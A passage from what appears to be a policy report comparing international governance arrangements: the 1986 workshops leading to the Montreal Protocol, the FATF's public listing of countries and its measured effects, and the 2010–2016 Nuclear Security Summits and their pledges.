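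The papers were damaging to both blocs. Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute, an environmental group, had estimated how much chlorine the atmosphere would contain in 2075 under each policy. Without controls, the level would be about 14 parts per billion. Bans on particular uses, such as aerosols, would leave it at 12 to 14, because manufacturers could sell the same CFCs for other uses. A cap at existing capacity would result in about 11, and a limit at 1984 output would result in 7. Mintzer concluded that neither the EC's proposal nor the Toronto Group's was adequate. Stephen Seidel of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated that if every country could produce as much per head as the EC's cap allowed, the world would lose about 7% of its ozone by 2050.

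John Hoffman, also of the EPA, explained why waiting was harmful. Of 100 kilograms of one common CFC released in 1987, 84 would still be in the atmosphere in 2000 and 56 in 2030. Merely holding concentrations steady would take an 85% cut in emissions.

Other participants suggested ways around the old dispute. Canadian officials proposed a global limit on emissions, divided among countries by population and national income, with each government free to choose how to meet its share. A Swedish official wanted to limit what each country used, counting imports but not exports, and participants suggested calling this "consumption". Several experts liked the idea of an interim agreement that governments would revise as the science improved. Others still supported the EC's approach and pointed out that steps already taken were hard to reverse.

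Since the workshop was not supposed to reach a consensus, Benedick closed it with a personal list of points on which he thought participants agreed. He listed, among other points, that chlorine from CFCs was harming the ozone layer and that nearly all countries considered the risks serious enough to warrant controls. He had an interest in finding agreement because he was about to negotiate for the government that wanted the strongest treaty.

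### Which positions moved

American industry moved first. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 producers and users, accepted international controls that same September, according to Benedick's (2005) Senate committee testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. On 26 September, two weeks after Leesburg, DuPont circulated a statement supporting a protocol to limit worldwide emissions. The company maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but output had returned to its mid-1970s level, and the models now consistently projected significant depletion if emissions reached three to five times the current level. Gibbs's middle rate would have produced a fivefold rise by 2050.

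In May, DuPont's manager had stressed failure and cost when discussing substitutes. In its later statement, the company said it could introduce them in volume in about five years, given "the necessary incentives", which neither the market nor regulators had supplied.

The Foreign Service Journal (2010) credits Leesburg with helping to persuade sceptical industry representatives that the threat was real. The timing is consistent with this, but manufacturers had already begun to shift. According to a timeline published by the New Jersey Institute of Technology, they first suggested in June, before Leesburg, that safe substitutes might be possible at a high enough price. A company as large as DuPont is also unlikely to have settled such an important policy from scratch in a fortnight. The workshop may have hastened the announcement or given DuPont's managers a better idea of what other governments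 would accept.

Foreign governments changed their positions less. Formal negotiations opened in Geneva on 1 December 1986. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients* (1986) reported that the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union were prepared to go beyond their earlier positions, though it was not yet clear how far. The EC, with Japanese support, also asked to postpone the next session. It would agree only to a study of the trade restrictions that the United States had proposed against countries that stayed out.

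India's position didn't change. An official from its industry ministry had helped write up one of the Leesburg sessions, but India attended none of the negotiating rounds and sent only a silent observer to Montreal. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early on that this was a "rich man's problem".

### From Leesburg to Montreal

The text negotiated over three rounds, in December, February and April, would freeze CFC use and then cut it by 20% and by a further 30%. By then, the greatest threat to it came from within the Reagan administration. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents, shows Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from several other departments reopening basic scientific questions in early 1987 and opposing the second cut. According to Benedick, some opponents suggested people could wear hats and sunglasses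 instead of cutting CFCs.

The Leesburg participant list includes people from the State Department, the EPA, NASA and the Energy Department, but nobody from Interior, Commerce or the White House budget office. Any common understanding the workshop created had not reached the officials who now disputed it. They might have resisted anyway, since they disliked regulation in general.

A May 1987 study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped to answer them. It estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 993,000 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the cost, and that the further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives. In June President Reagan approved every option that the State Department and the EPA had supported.

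Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer on 16 September 1987, and 24 countries and the EC signed it in Montreal. The U.S. Department of State's *Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a cable to American embassies, sets out the terms. The table compares these terms with what participants had discussed at the workshops.

| Question | Workshops, 1986 | Protocol, 1987 |
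|---|---|---|
| What to limit | Capacity, particular uses, emissions or national consumption | Production and consumption of five CFCs |
| How far | No agreement, though several papers favoured at least a freeze | Freeze from July 1989, cuts of 20% by 1994 and 50% by 1999 |
| Other chemicals | Rand Corporation projections for halons, used in fire extinguishers, and solvents | Freeze on three halons |
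| Countries that stay out | A German legal paper proposed import controls, and an EPA paper discussed trade measures to encourage joining | No imports from them of the chemicals or of products containing them |
| Developing countries | Papers argued for continued access to CFCs | Ten-year delay for countries with low consumption |
| New evidence | Interim agreement with early review | Regular reassessment, beginning with a scientific review in 1989 |

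Some of the Protocol's provisions are consistent with the workshops having had an effect. Its formula for a country's consumption, production plus imports minus exports, is close to the Swedish paper's but leaves out CFCs contained in traded products. Its review clause also resembles what participants discussed at Leesburg. Both ideas could have arisen without a workshop, though, and American negotiators would probably have pressed for trade limits and reviews anyway. The 50% cut in CFC use came from the negotiations, in which the United States at one stage sought a 95% reduction and the EC, Japan and the Soviet Union resisted going beyond 20%.

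The trade limits gave countries a stronger reason to join. Under an ordinary agreement to restrain production, a country that stays out can keep selling the product while others bear the cost. Under the Protocol, a country that stayed out would lose its largest export markets and might have trouble buying CFCs. The Protocol also took effect only once eleven countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no government risked being bound while its main competitors were not.

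### What else could have produced the treaty

American law explains much of the timing. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act had let the EPA regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to endanger health by affecting the ozone layer, without conclusive proof. The University of Oregon's *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances* records in its timeline that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued to make the EPA act, and that members of Congress were threatening unilateral cuts and trade bans. The State Department warned in 1987 that without an international agreement the courts would probably force the EPA to impose cuts on American firms alone. A treaty that also bound their European competitors was better for those firms. This pressure would have existed without the Rome and Leesburg workshops. It explains why Washington and American industry wanted a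 treaty with trade provisions, but not as well why the EC accepted one.

DuPont's commercial position explains some of the content. Few customers will pay several times as much for a substitute while CFCs are cheap and plentiful. A legal limit makes CFCs scarce, raises their price and creates a market for alternatives, which favors a company already researching them. But DuPont had published its findings on alternatives in 1980, so the threat of regulation at home and the return of growth better explain why it changed its mind in 1986 than its prospects in substitutes alone. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, in March 1988 the company still refused a request to stop making CFCs, but three weeks later it agreed to do so as substitutes became available. Also in March, an international panel reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere.

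The role of the Antarctic ozone hole is more contested. British scientists published its discovery in May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference. *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, a teaching case by Goodman and Bogart, says the discovery prompted the Reagan administration to intensify its talks with industry and foreign governments. Benedick says most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the negotiations, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes.

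Records from the time mostly support Benedick. At Leesburg, Robert Watson of NASA asked participants not to let the hole influence their approach to a protocol until scientists had studied it for a year or two. DuPont's statement did not mention the hole, and cited measurements showing no lasting change in global ozone over twenty years. The first results of the expedition that linked the hole to chlorine came out on 30 September 1987, two weeks after governments adopted the Protocol. The hole probably drew public and congressional attention to ozone depletion, but it can't account for the particular limits in the treaty. It had far more influence on what governments did afterward.

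The workshops seem to be one reason the treaty came easily once the United States was pushing for it, rather than its cause. They weakened the case for the aerosol ban and the capacity cap, the two proposals that had blocked agreement in 1985, and gave officials other designs to work with. Without the workshops, governments would have resumed negotiating under the same American pressure, but from those two proposals.

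### Companies in the room and conditions that are hard to repeat

Companies both helped and delayed the process. They supplied most of the production figures that the Rome workshop used, and no one else could say what substitutes would cost. They also used their seats to dispute every forecast that might have justified controls. Benedick accuses the European firms of going further, saying that their executives served on official delegations and that his team once came across an EC negotiating instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. American firms stayed out of the campaign against the treaty in Washington in 1987, and later endorsed Reagan's position.

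The difference lay largely in what each group had to lose. European producers exported about a third of their output and had room to grow under the EC's cap. American producers had already lost the aerosol market and faced stricter rules at home. Both groups had attended the Leesburg workshop, but that seems to have mattered less than the US government's readiness to act without its producers' consent.

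Few other problems are as easy to regulate. CFCs went into thousands of products, but few companies made them. David Pearce, an economist who presented the EC's approach at Leesburg, pointed out that this made a production limit simple to monitor. The main producers could also make the replacements, so they could give up CFCs and stay in the business. Governments could detect each other's breaches through trade and production records.

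The substitutes were less ready than this may suggest. Benedick says that the best available technology could not initially meet the 1987 targets, and that the Protocol set off the search for substitutes by making it certain that the market for CFCs would shrink. Four months after Montreal, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. The telephone company AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a compound derived from citrus fruit. Governments that wait for a cheap replacement before setting limits may therefore wait a long time, although in this case DuPont had told governments roughly how many years it would need.

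### Tightening the limits

The review clause soon mattered more than the original cuts. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that the head of the EPA called for a complete phase-out in September 1988, before the Protocol was in force. European governments and the United States agreed on faster cuts in March 1989, but developing countries objected to the cost of substitutes.

In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. China and India had not signed in Montreal, and neither the workshops nor the trade limits alone had been enough to bring them in. Both joined after the London agreement.

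Governments used informal talks again to address hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Several governments resisted formal negotiations for years, and delegates discussed the technical questions in workshops in 2014 and 2015 before negotiations opened. In 2016, in Kigali, the parties amended the Protocol to reduce the use of hydrofluorocarbons in stages.

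## The Financial Action Task Force: recommendations backed by a public list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, a treaty whose parties could cut off trade with countries that stayed out, the FATF has no treaty behind it and cannot penalise anyone. Most of the world's governments have still written its recommendations into law.

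Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime so that they look lawful. The United States made it a crime in the 1980s. The political scientist Julia Morse explains in a talk published by the UCLA Burkle Center that American officials soon saw that a national law would not solve the problem and would put their own banks at a disadvantage. They took the matter to the G7, whose leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989. A handful of other states, mostly European, joined the G7 members in it. The FATF had a one-year mandate to study how countries fought drug money, and in April 1990 it issued 40 recommendations. Members kept renewing the mandate, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 they extended the standards to terrorist financing.

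Most of the recommendations are specific enough for an outsider to check. Governments should make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transfers, and create an agency to analyse the reports. The instruction that banks look harder at riskier customers is much less specific, because there is no agreed way to tell which customers those are.

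### The first blacklist, 2000 to 2006

For ten years the members relied on reviewing one another's laws. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021), a conference paper later expanded and published, reports that the members considered a blacklist and rejected it. In 2000 they began naming "non-cooperative countries and territories". They listed 23 in all, none of them a member at the time, and removed the last in 2006.

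Some of the listed governments complied, some complied in part and others ignored the list. Nauru, a Pacific island state, gave way, but it also faced an American embargo, so the list may not have been what persuaded it. Robert Kudrle's study of bank flows in 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 found little systematic effect, according to *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021). The list also caused resentment, because a group of mostly rich countries was judging outsiders by rules the outsiders had not helped to write. The members wanted the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank to help assess countries, but both institutions disliked the coercion. The members added no names after 2001.

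The present list dates from February 2010, after the G20 leaders had asked for one. Its designers seem to have learned from the first list. Members can appear on it, and Greece did in the first year. The FATF bases listing on published ratings and tells each listed country what it has to fix. It also gave the main list a mild title about improving compliance, which spared its members the diplomatic strain of openly condemning a state.

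### From evaluation to listing and back

The process begins with a mutual evaluation, a peer review that each country has undergone roughly once every ten years. Experts from other governments and international organisations follow a handbook of nearly 200 pages. They first grade technical compliance, or how well the country's laws meet each of the 40 recommendations, on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. Since 2013 they have also graded effectiveness, from high to low, on 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors win convictions for money laundering. The government comments on a draft, and the FATF's members debate the report before publishing it.

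Countries outside the FATF go through the same review in one of nine regional bodies, whose members have promised to apply the standards. The whole network covers more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF, 2025). G20 governments later used a similar design for reviews of tax secrecy.

Poor grades lead to a referral. In the last round of evaluations, a country was referred if it had 20 or more failing grades on technical compliance or low grades on six of the 11 outcomes. It then normally had a year to improve before the members decided whether to list it.

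The FATF updates two public lists three times a year. Countries on the grey list, which are under "increased monitoring", have committed to fixing their deficiencies within agreed timeframes, according to the FATF's statement *grey list* (2026). The black list covers countries with more serious failings, and the FATF calls on all governments to act on these. In October 2026 it asked for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and for extra checks on dealings with Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). These are also requests, which take effect through each government's own law.

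A country leaves the grey list in stages. Côte d'Ivoire went on it on 25 October 2024. In June 2026 the FATF found that the government had substantially completed its action plan. Assessors then visited to check that the reforms were working and would last, and the members removed the country on 30 October, as allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reports. A government that moves too slowly risks a harsher step. At the same meeting, the members warned Vietnam that they would consider such a step if it did not make tangible improvements by their next meeting.

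South Africa, a member since 2003, went through every stage. Evaluators visited in late 2019, and the FATF published their report in October 2021. They failed the country on 20 of the 40 recommendations, the minimum for a referral, and rated none of the 11 outcomes above moderate. The government had about a year to respond. The Treasury drafted a bill to amend five laws on trusts, companies, charities, financial intelligence and financial regulation, and presented it as a way to avoid the grey list. Parliament passed it along with an update to the terrorism law, and both became law in December 2022.

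The members still added South Africa to the list in February 2023, along with Nigeria, according to the statement reproduced in Politicsweb's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 22-24 February 2023* (2023). South Africa's action plan had 22 items, most of which concerned using the law. For example, the police had to investigate more cases of serious laundering, and officials had to keep reliable records of who really owned companies. By June 2025 the government had substantially completed all 22 items. The members removed South Africa from the list that October, along with Nigeria, Mozambique and Burkina Faso, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Concludes Fourth Plenary Under Mexican Presidency* (2025).

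So the threat of listing came before the new statutes, and South Africa spent most of its 32 months on the list enforcing them. The country had its own reasons to act, since a long judicial inquiry had just exposed large-scale corruption under President Jacob Zuma. But the Treasury's bill closely followed the evaluators' findings, and its timing followed the FATF's deadline.

### Why banks do most of the enforcing

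Grey-listing a country does not oblige foreign banks to do anything. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that American banks' duties come from American law, which does not require extra checks on every customer with a link to a grey-listed country. But the law does require banks to judge how risky their customers are, and regulators punish banks that do this badly. Fines for such failures came to nearly $2 billion in 2021, Morse says, and Standard Chartered has paid $1.1 billion for money-laundering and sanctions breaches.

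Banks therefore need some measure of risk, and one of the main things they look at is the customer's country. The FATF's list is public, clear and easy to enter into a scoring model. A bank that ignores it and lets a criminal transfer through may have to explain itself to a regulator, but it has little to lose by delaying an honest payment from a listed country. Some regulators also encourage firms to use the list. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas, in its *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026), asked firms to consider taking listed countries' risks into account, while noting that the FATF does not call for enhanced checks on them.

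Customers in a listed country may then face slower and more expensive payments, and some foreign banks may close their accounts there. Local banks bear part of the losses and begin asking their government for stricter regulation, which banks seldom do. In the Philippines, foreign bank lending changed little when the country first went on the grey list, but it dropped sharply when the FATF threatened a more severe listing. Companies that handle money sent home by Filipinos abroad became important advocates of reform.

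### What listing changes

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) and a later book, Morse compares how quickly listed and unlisted states criminalised terrorist financing, counting only laws that meet the FATF's standard. After 60 months, almost all listed states had such a law, compared with about 25% of unlisted states. Listed states were eight times more likely to adopt one, even though they had started further behind. In 2009, none of the states that the FATF went on to list had such a law, compared with about 20% of those it never listed.

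In September 2001 the United Nations Security Council passed a resolution that legally required every state to criminalise terrorist financing. Governments passed many laws in response, but most had large gaps, and by 2009 only about 20 countries had strong ones. By 2015, with the public list in operation, more than 100 did. The legal duty was the same throughout, but the list publicly identified countries that had not met it.

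These figures do not show why governments wanted to get off the list. Countries typically had to pass an adequate law to be removed, so we would expect near-universal adoption whatever their reason for wanting to leave, including embarrassment or American pressure. Morse's explanation is financial. She finds that listed countries complied fastest where cross-border banking mattered most to them, and that listing reduced foreign bank lending. Other researchers who have tested the effect on lending disagree about it.

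| Study | Sample | What it measures | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–2015 | Foreign lending to the country's banks | Fall of about 15% |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of them listed, 2000–2017 | New foreign capital arriving each quarter | Fall of 7.6% of GDP |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | 135 countries, 47 of them listed, same period as Morse | Same as Morse | Fall of under 3%, not distinguishable from zero |

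Hundreds of things affect capital flows, so Kida and Paetzold began their IMF working paper's analysis with 2,842 candidate variables, including interest rates, commodity prices and credit ratings. They used lasso, a statistical method that discards variables that add little, to pick out those that predicted either capital flows or grey-listing. They then held these constant and estimated the effect of grey-listing. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in capital flows runs from 4.6% to 10.5% of GDP. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3% to 3.6% of GDP.

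The size of the estimate is a reason for caution. According to the study, it is close to a typical quarterly fall in the countries hit by the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. A notice that requires nothing of investors seems unlikely to do that much by itself. The estimate also covers the three quarters before and after each announcement, and it shrinks to 4.8% of GDP when the window is one quarter on each side. Some of the money may have left because of troubles that also made the country a candidate for listing. However, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) points out that investors may have seen the listing coming. If so, a study looking only at the day of the announcement would find too small an effect.

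Case-Ruchala and Nance reran Morse's analysis and reproduced her result with her sample, which missing data had reduced to 656 observations (one for each country in each quarter). When they dropped the control variables, which had made little difference, they could use 2,680 observations, and the effect almost vanished. Using a newer method on data up to 2020, they also found no significant effect on bank lending, portfolio investment, direct investment or World Bank aid. These results don't rule out an effect. For bank lending, the confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 35% to a rise of 26%, which includes Morse's figure.

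The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Kida and Paetzold found that inflows recovered within about a year, and such a short interruption in new money would hardly change the total that a country's banks owe abroad. This can't explain why the two teams disagree about direct investment, though.

People who help banks to screen customers also told Case-Ruchala and Nance that banks use dozens or even hundreds of lists and buy detailed information on individual clients. A list of countries is crude by comparison. A 107-question form that large international banks designed for checking one another has no question about the FATF's lists. Case-Ruchala and Nance conclude that governments comply because they believe listing will hurt them, whether or not it does. If that is right, a forum without powers can win compliance through a penalty that exists mainly in officials'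 expectations. The pressure might then weaken if finance ministries came to believe the sceptical studies.

### The objections and the FATF's changes

Passing a law against money laundering is easier than enforcing it. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96% of states are compliant or largely compliant with the recommendation to criminalise money laundering, yet data leaks have shown banks helping clients to hide money on a huge scale. In experiments by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, many banks offered services to fictitious customers whose requests should have aroused suspicion, and mentioning the FATF made no significant difference.

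It is harder to say whether crime has fallen. Morse says that countries with comprehensive laws on terrorist financing have fewer and less deadly attacks afterwards, but she does not claim that the laws are the cause. Nobody has good data on money laundering.

The FATF has responded by giving more weight to results. A new round of evaluations began with reports on Belgium and Malaysia, adopted in October 2025. Each country now receives a roadmap of its most important tasks, with deadlines (FATF, 2026). The FATF's president said in October 2026 that evaluators had rated 84% of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

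Enforcement through banks also harms people who have done nothing wrong. A bank may find it cheaper to stop serving a poor country than to check each customer there, which leaves migrants' families and charities struggling to receive money. The FATF cannot order banks to return. *National Law Review* advises American banks to reassess their risks when a country leaves the list rather than automatically relax their controls.

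Governments have also used the standard on charities as grounds for restricting them. The FATF's text called non-profit organisations "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist abuse until members removed the phrase in 2016. In June 2026 they updated the recommendation on terrorist-financing sanctions to include the UN's exemptions for humanitarian aid, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Publishes Outcomes from June 2026 Plenary* (2026). The revised text gives charities more protection, but a cautious bank can still refuse a transfer.

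The FATF had 39 members when Morse spoke, about a fifth of the jurisdictions that have promised to follow its standards. Al-Jarani, writing for the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, argues that rich countries have imposed a failed model on poor ones, which cannot spare the money to apply it but cannot risk a blacklisting. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted 87 countries that had ever been listed. Of those on the list at the time, 12 were in Africa and only three, Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands, belonged to the Global North. Bulgaria and Monaco have since left. Germany and Brazil, which were never on the list, were slower to pass comprehensive laws on terrorist financing than some listed countries. *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, adds that members have let their own political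 interests influence listing decisions.

The FATF has made some concessions. In October 2024 its members agreed new criteria for the current round, which give priority to members, high-income countries and countries with large financial sectors. The members will not normally review one of the least developed countries for listing unless it poses a significant risk, and they will give such a country up to two years to improve first. They expected these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries on the list. In October 2026 the members also agreed to tailor assessments to low-capacity countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica have attended meetings as guests, who can speak for their regions but do not take part in the members' decisions.

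The new criteria should bring more scrutiny to rich countries. The United States, the FATF's most powerful member, is an early case. Morse points out that American laws on trusts and real estate have allowed foreigners to hide money in the country. The members adopted their evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and plan to publish it in December.

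## The Nuclear Security Summits: national pledges without a lasting institution

The FATF's list has force because banks and finance ministries outside the organisation react to it. The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 had no similar outside pressure. Their organisers relied on presidents and prime ministers announcing to one another what their countries would do, knowing they would meet again two years later.

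The summits concerned highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons. A terrorist group is unlikely to build the large, expensive plant needed to produce either, but one that stole enough might be able to make a crude bomb. During the Cold War, civilian research centres in American and Soviet client states acquired reactors that ran on HEU. At one point more than 50 countries held weapons-usable material, often under weak security. In Prague in April 2009, US President Barack Obama called for a summit as part of an effort to secure all vulnerable material within four years, according to the Swedish research institute SIPRI.

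Governments had always treated the guarding of this material as a purely national matter, and no international inspector checked how well they did it. The main treaty, the 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, covered civil material in transit between countries. In 2005 its parties agreed on an amendment that extended it to storage, use and facilities, but few had ratified it. Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations for the summits, writes in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that experts already knew how to improve nuclear security, but governments lacked the political will to make hard and often expensive decisions, and only leaders could supply that will.

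Leaders or senior representatives of 47 countries met in Washington in April 2010. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Altogether, 53 countries took part. The organisers thought a meeting of nearly 200 leaders would achieve little, so they chose a smaller group of countries from different regions and with different attitudes to nuclear weapons. It included India, Pakistan and Israel, which have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but not Iran or North Korea. Nuclear companies held their own summits alongside these meetings.

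### House gifts and gift baskets

At each summit the leaders adopted a communiqué by consensus. Its recommendations were voluntary and full of caveats, according to *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. The organisers therefore expected each leader to bring a specific national promise as well, which diplomats called a "house gift". Other delegations could not weaken a house gift because it did not need their consent. Australia closed a reactor that ran on highly enriched uranium (HEU) and sent its spent fuel to the United States. In 2014 Japan pledged to eliminate over 500 kilograms of HEU and plutonium, and Italy and Belgium reported that they had kept their 2012 promises to eliminate some of theirs, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

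The "gift basket", which first appeared in Seoul, was a joint pledge by whichever countries wanted to make it. The baskets covered subjects such as the transport of nuclear material, cyber security and threats from employees with inside access. A country could decline to join a basket but could not block it. The drawback was that the countries whose conduct mattered most could stay out. According to Contreras's *Nuclear Security Summit Joint Commitments*, the United States signed 16 baskets in 2014, more than any other participant. Algeria signed six.

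The two-year interval gave these promises a deadline. Officials had to find something for their leader to announce, and the leader would have to account for it at the next summit. One year after the first summit, the Arms Control Association (2011) found that governments had completed about 60% of their pledges. By February 2012, a month before the Seoul summit, the Arms Control Association (2012) put the figure at about 80%. Mexico and Ukraine got rid of their last HEU in the month of the Seoul summit, and Argentina did so in the month of the final one. Leaders' offices may have timed some announcements to suit the calendar, which would make the summits look more effective than they were, but the deadline still gave officials a reason to keep the work on schedule.

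### Who counted the pledges

Nobody had the authority to judge whether a state had kept its pledges, so governments and private groups made their own tallies. The White House (2016) published one before the last summit. The fullest is in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018), a report for the Arms Control Association and the Fissile Materials Working Group, a coalition of non-governmental organisations.

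| Source | Pledges counted | Main evidence | Share fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Control Association, April 2011 | 54, from 29 countries in 2010 | Open sources | About 60% |
| Arms Control Association, March 2012 | More than 60, from 2010 | Open sources | About 80% |
| White House, March 2016 | Over 260, from the first three summits | The host government's own count | Over three-quarters |
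| Kutchesfahani and colleagues, July 2018 | Over 935, from all four summits | Mainly states' progress reports | No overall figure |

According to remarks on the Seoul summit published by the New Zealand site Scoop, countries had already fulfilled 90% of their 2010 pledges.

The totals differ mostly because they include different things. The White House expected nearly 90 new pledges in 2016, which would bring its total to about 350. Kutchesfahani and colleagues counted 935, between 8 and 30 for each country, by listing the actions that governments described in their reports and statements. Many of these were workshops or training courses that governments had already held, so the figure is a better measure of activity than of promises kept.

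It is also largely the states' own account. All 53 countries issued at least one progress report, but before the Seoul summit they rejected a common reporting form, so each government chose what to include. Kutchesfahani and colleagues asked embassies in Washington to confirm their draft profiles, and did not assess how far countries had carried out the gift baskets. At the last summit, some governments signed a gift basket on reporting, the *Joint Statement on Consolidated Reporting*, which describes the number of existing requests for information as a potential burden.

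### Uranium removed and treaties ratified

Removing highly enriched uranium (HEU) is easier to confirm than most of these pledges. Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that became free of HEU between December 2010 and August 2017. Neakrase (2026), in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, counts 15 countries that eliminated their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material during the summit period. By 2018 only 22 countries had any left, and South America, Southeast Asia, and Central and Eastern Europe had no HEU.

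The summits were not responsible for all of this. The number of countries with such material had fallen from more than 50, and 14 or 15 removals account for only about half of the drop. American-led programmes had been securing and removing Soviet material since the 1990s, and they expanded worldwide after the attacks of September 2001. Five of the 14 countries on the list, Serbia, Austria, Jamaica, Uzbekistan and Ghana, never took part in a summit. Some house gifts were probably removals that governments had already planned. The summits seem to have brought many of them forward, and removing material five years earlier is still useful if thieves might have reached it in the meantime.

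The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, officially keeps the convention and records its ratifications. The 2005 amendment could take effect only after 101 parties to the original treaty had ratified it. Ratifications grew at least fourfold after 2009 and reached 101 just before the last summit, so the amendment came into force in May 2016. By mid-2018, 47 of the 53 summit participants had ratified it, as had 69 of the roughly 100 other parties to the convention. Participants were more likely to ratify, but the organisers had invited many countries with an active interest in the subject. So many non-participants also ratified that the summits can't have been the only influence.

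Political pledges clearly helped bring the binding treaty into force, although governments had negotiated it five years before the first summit. The leaders brought about ratification, which many parliaments and ministries had neglected.

The amended convention is binding but hard to check. Kees Nederlof, a Dutch ambassador who worked on the summits, points out in an essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues that the convention has no verification measures. Each party must tell the IAEA what laws it has passed to carry out the convention. But only a small portion of the parties to the original text had met the same duty, and the IAEA was reluctant to say how many. Outsiders could more easily check a house gift that pledged to ship out uranium by a given date.

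The evidence on voluntary peer review is mixed. The IAEA sends foreign experts to examine a country's nuclear security at its government's request. Kutchesfahani and colleagues' figures imply 27 such missions from 2010 to 2016 (nearly four a year), compared with 48 in the previous fourteen years (a little over three a year). Donations to the IAEA's nuclear security fund rose much faster, from €18 million in 2011 to €47.5 million in 2016. The agency's regular budget for nuclear security was only €5.4 million in 2016, so most of the work depended on money that donors could stop giving.

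### From a gift basket to an Agency circular

The IAEA publishes detailed but non-binding recommendations on guarding nuclear material. At the 2014 summit in The Hague, 35 countries promised to follow them by signing a joint pledge, or "gift basket", sponsored by the Netherlands. *Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation*, a summary by the World Institute for Nuclear Security, lists four commitments: to subscribe to the IAEA's basic principles, "meet the intent" of its recommendations, keep improving security (for instance by accepting peer reviews), and ensure that the people responsible for security are demonstrably competent.

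Of the eight nuclear-armed countries at the summit, the United States, Britain, France and Israel signed, while Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not. On 9 October 2014 the Netherlands sent the text to the IAEA on behalf of the signatories and asked it to circulate the statement to all members. It became Information Circular 869, which any IAEA member could join, including those never invited to a summit. In November 2015 Jordan became the 36th subscriber and the first to join outside the summits, according to the White House's *Update on Joint Statement on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation*. Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit* reports that China and India joined at the 2016 summit. Switzerland joined in 2020.

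Holgate argues that the statement makes the IAEA's guidelines binding at the national level, because subscribers promise to write them into their regulations. But the guidelines become binding only in countries that actually do so. Subscribers commit to "meet the intent" of the guidelines, and each government judges for itself whether it has. The *Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group, treats its 14 proposed actions for subscribers as optional. Issuing the statement as an IAEA circular did allow many more countries to join a small group's pledge without reopening the text. Other gift baskets became circulars in the same way, but few countries have joined most of them since 2016.

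### What the summits left out

The leaders dealt with civil material and left aside the far larger quantity in military programmes. Fewer than ten countries have military material, and governments without nuclear weapons never agreed on what they wanted those countries to disclose. The summits also produced no common standards and no body to enforce them. In 2014 Rohlfing, speaking for NTI, urged leaders to use the two remaining meetings to build a shared system that could hold countries to account, but many governments still regarded nuclear security as a domestic matter.

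Russia did not attend the last summit. Its absence mattered more than the drop from 53 countries to 52 suggests, because Russia and the United States together hold 79% of the world's weapons-usable material (NTI, 2026). Holgate says Russia afterwards tried to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits.

### After the last summit

By 2016 leaders were tired of the meetings and agreed to end them. Like the later AI summits, the series had no secretariat. To continue its work, the participants approved action plans for five existing bodies and initiatives, including the IAEA, the United Nations and Interpol. The senior officials who had prepared the summits were to keep meeting in a Nuclear Security Contact Group open to other countries.

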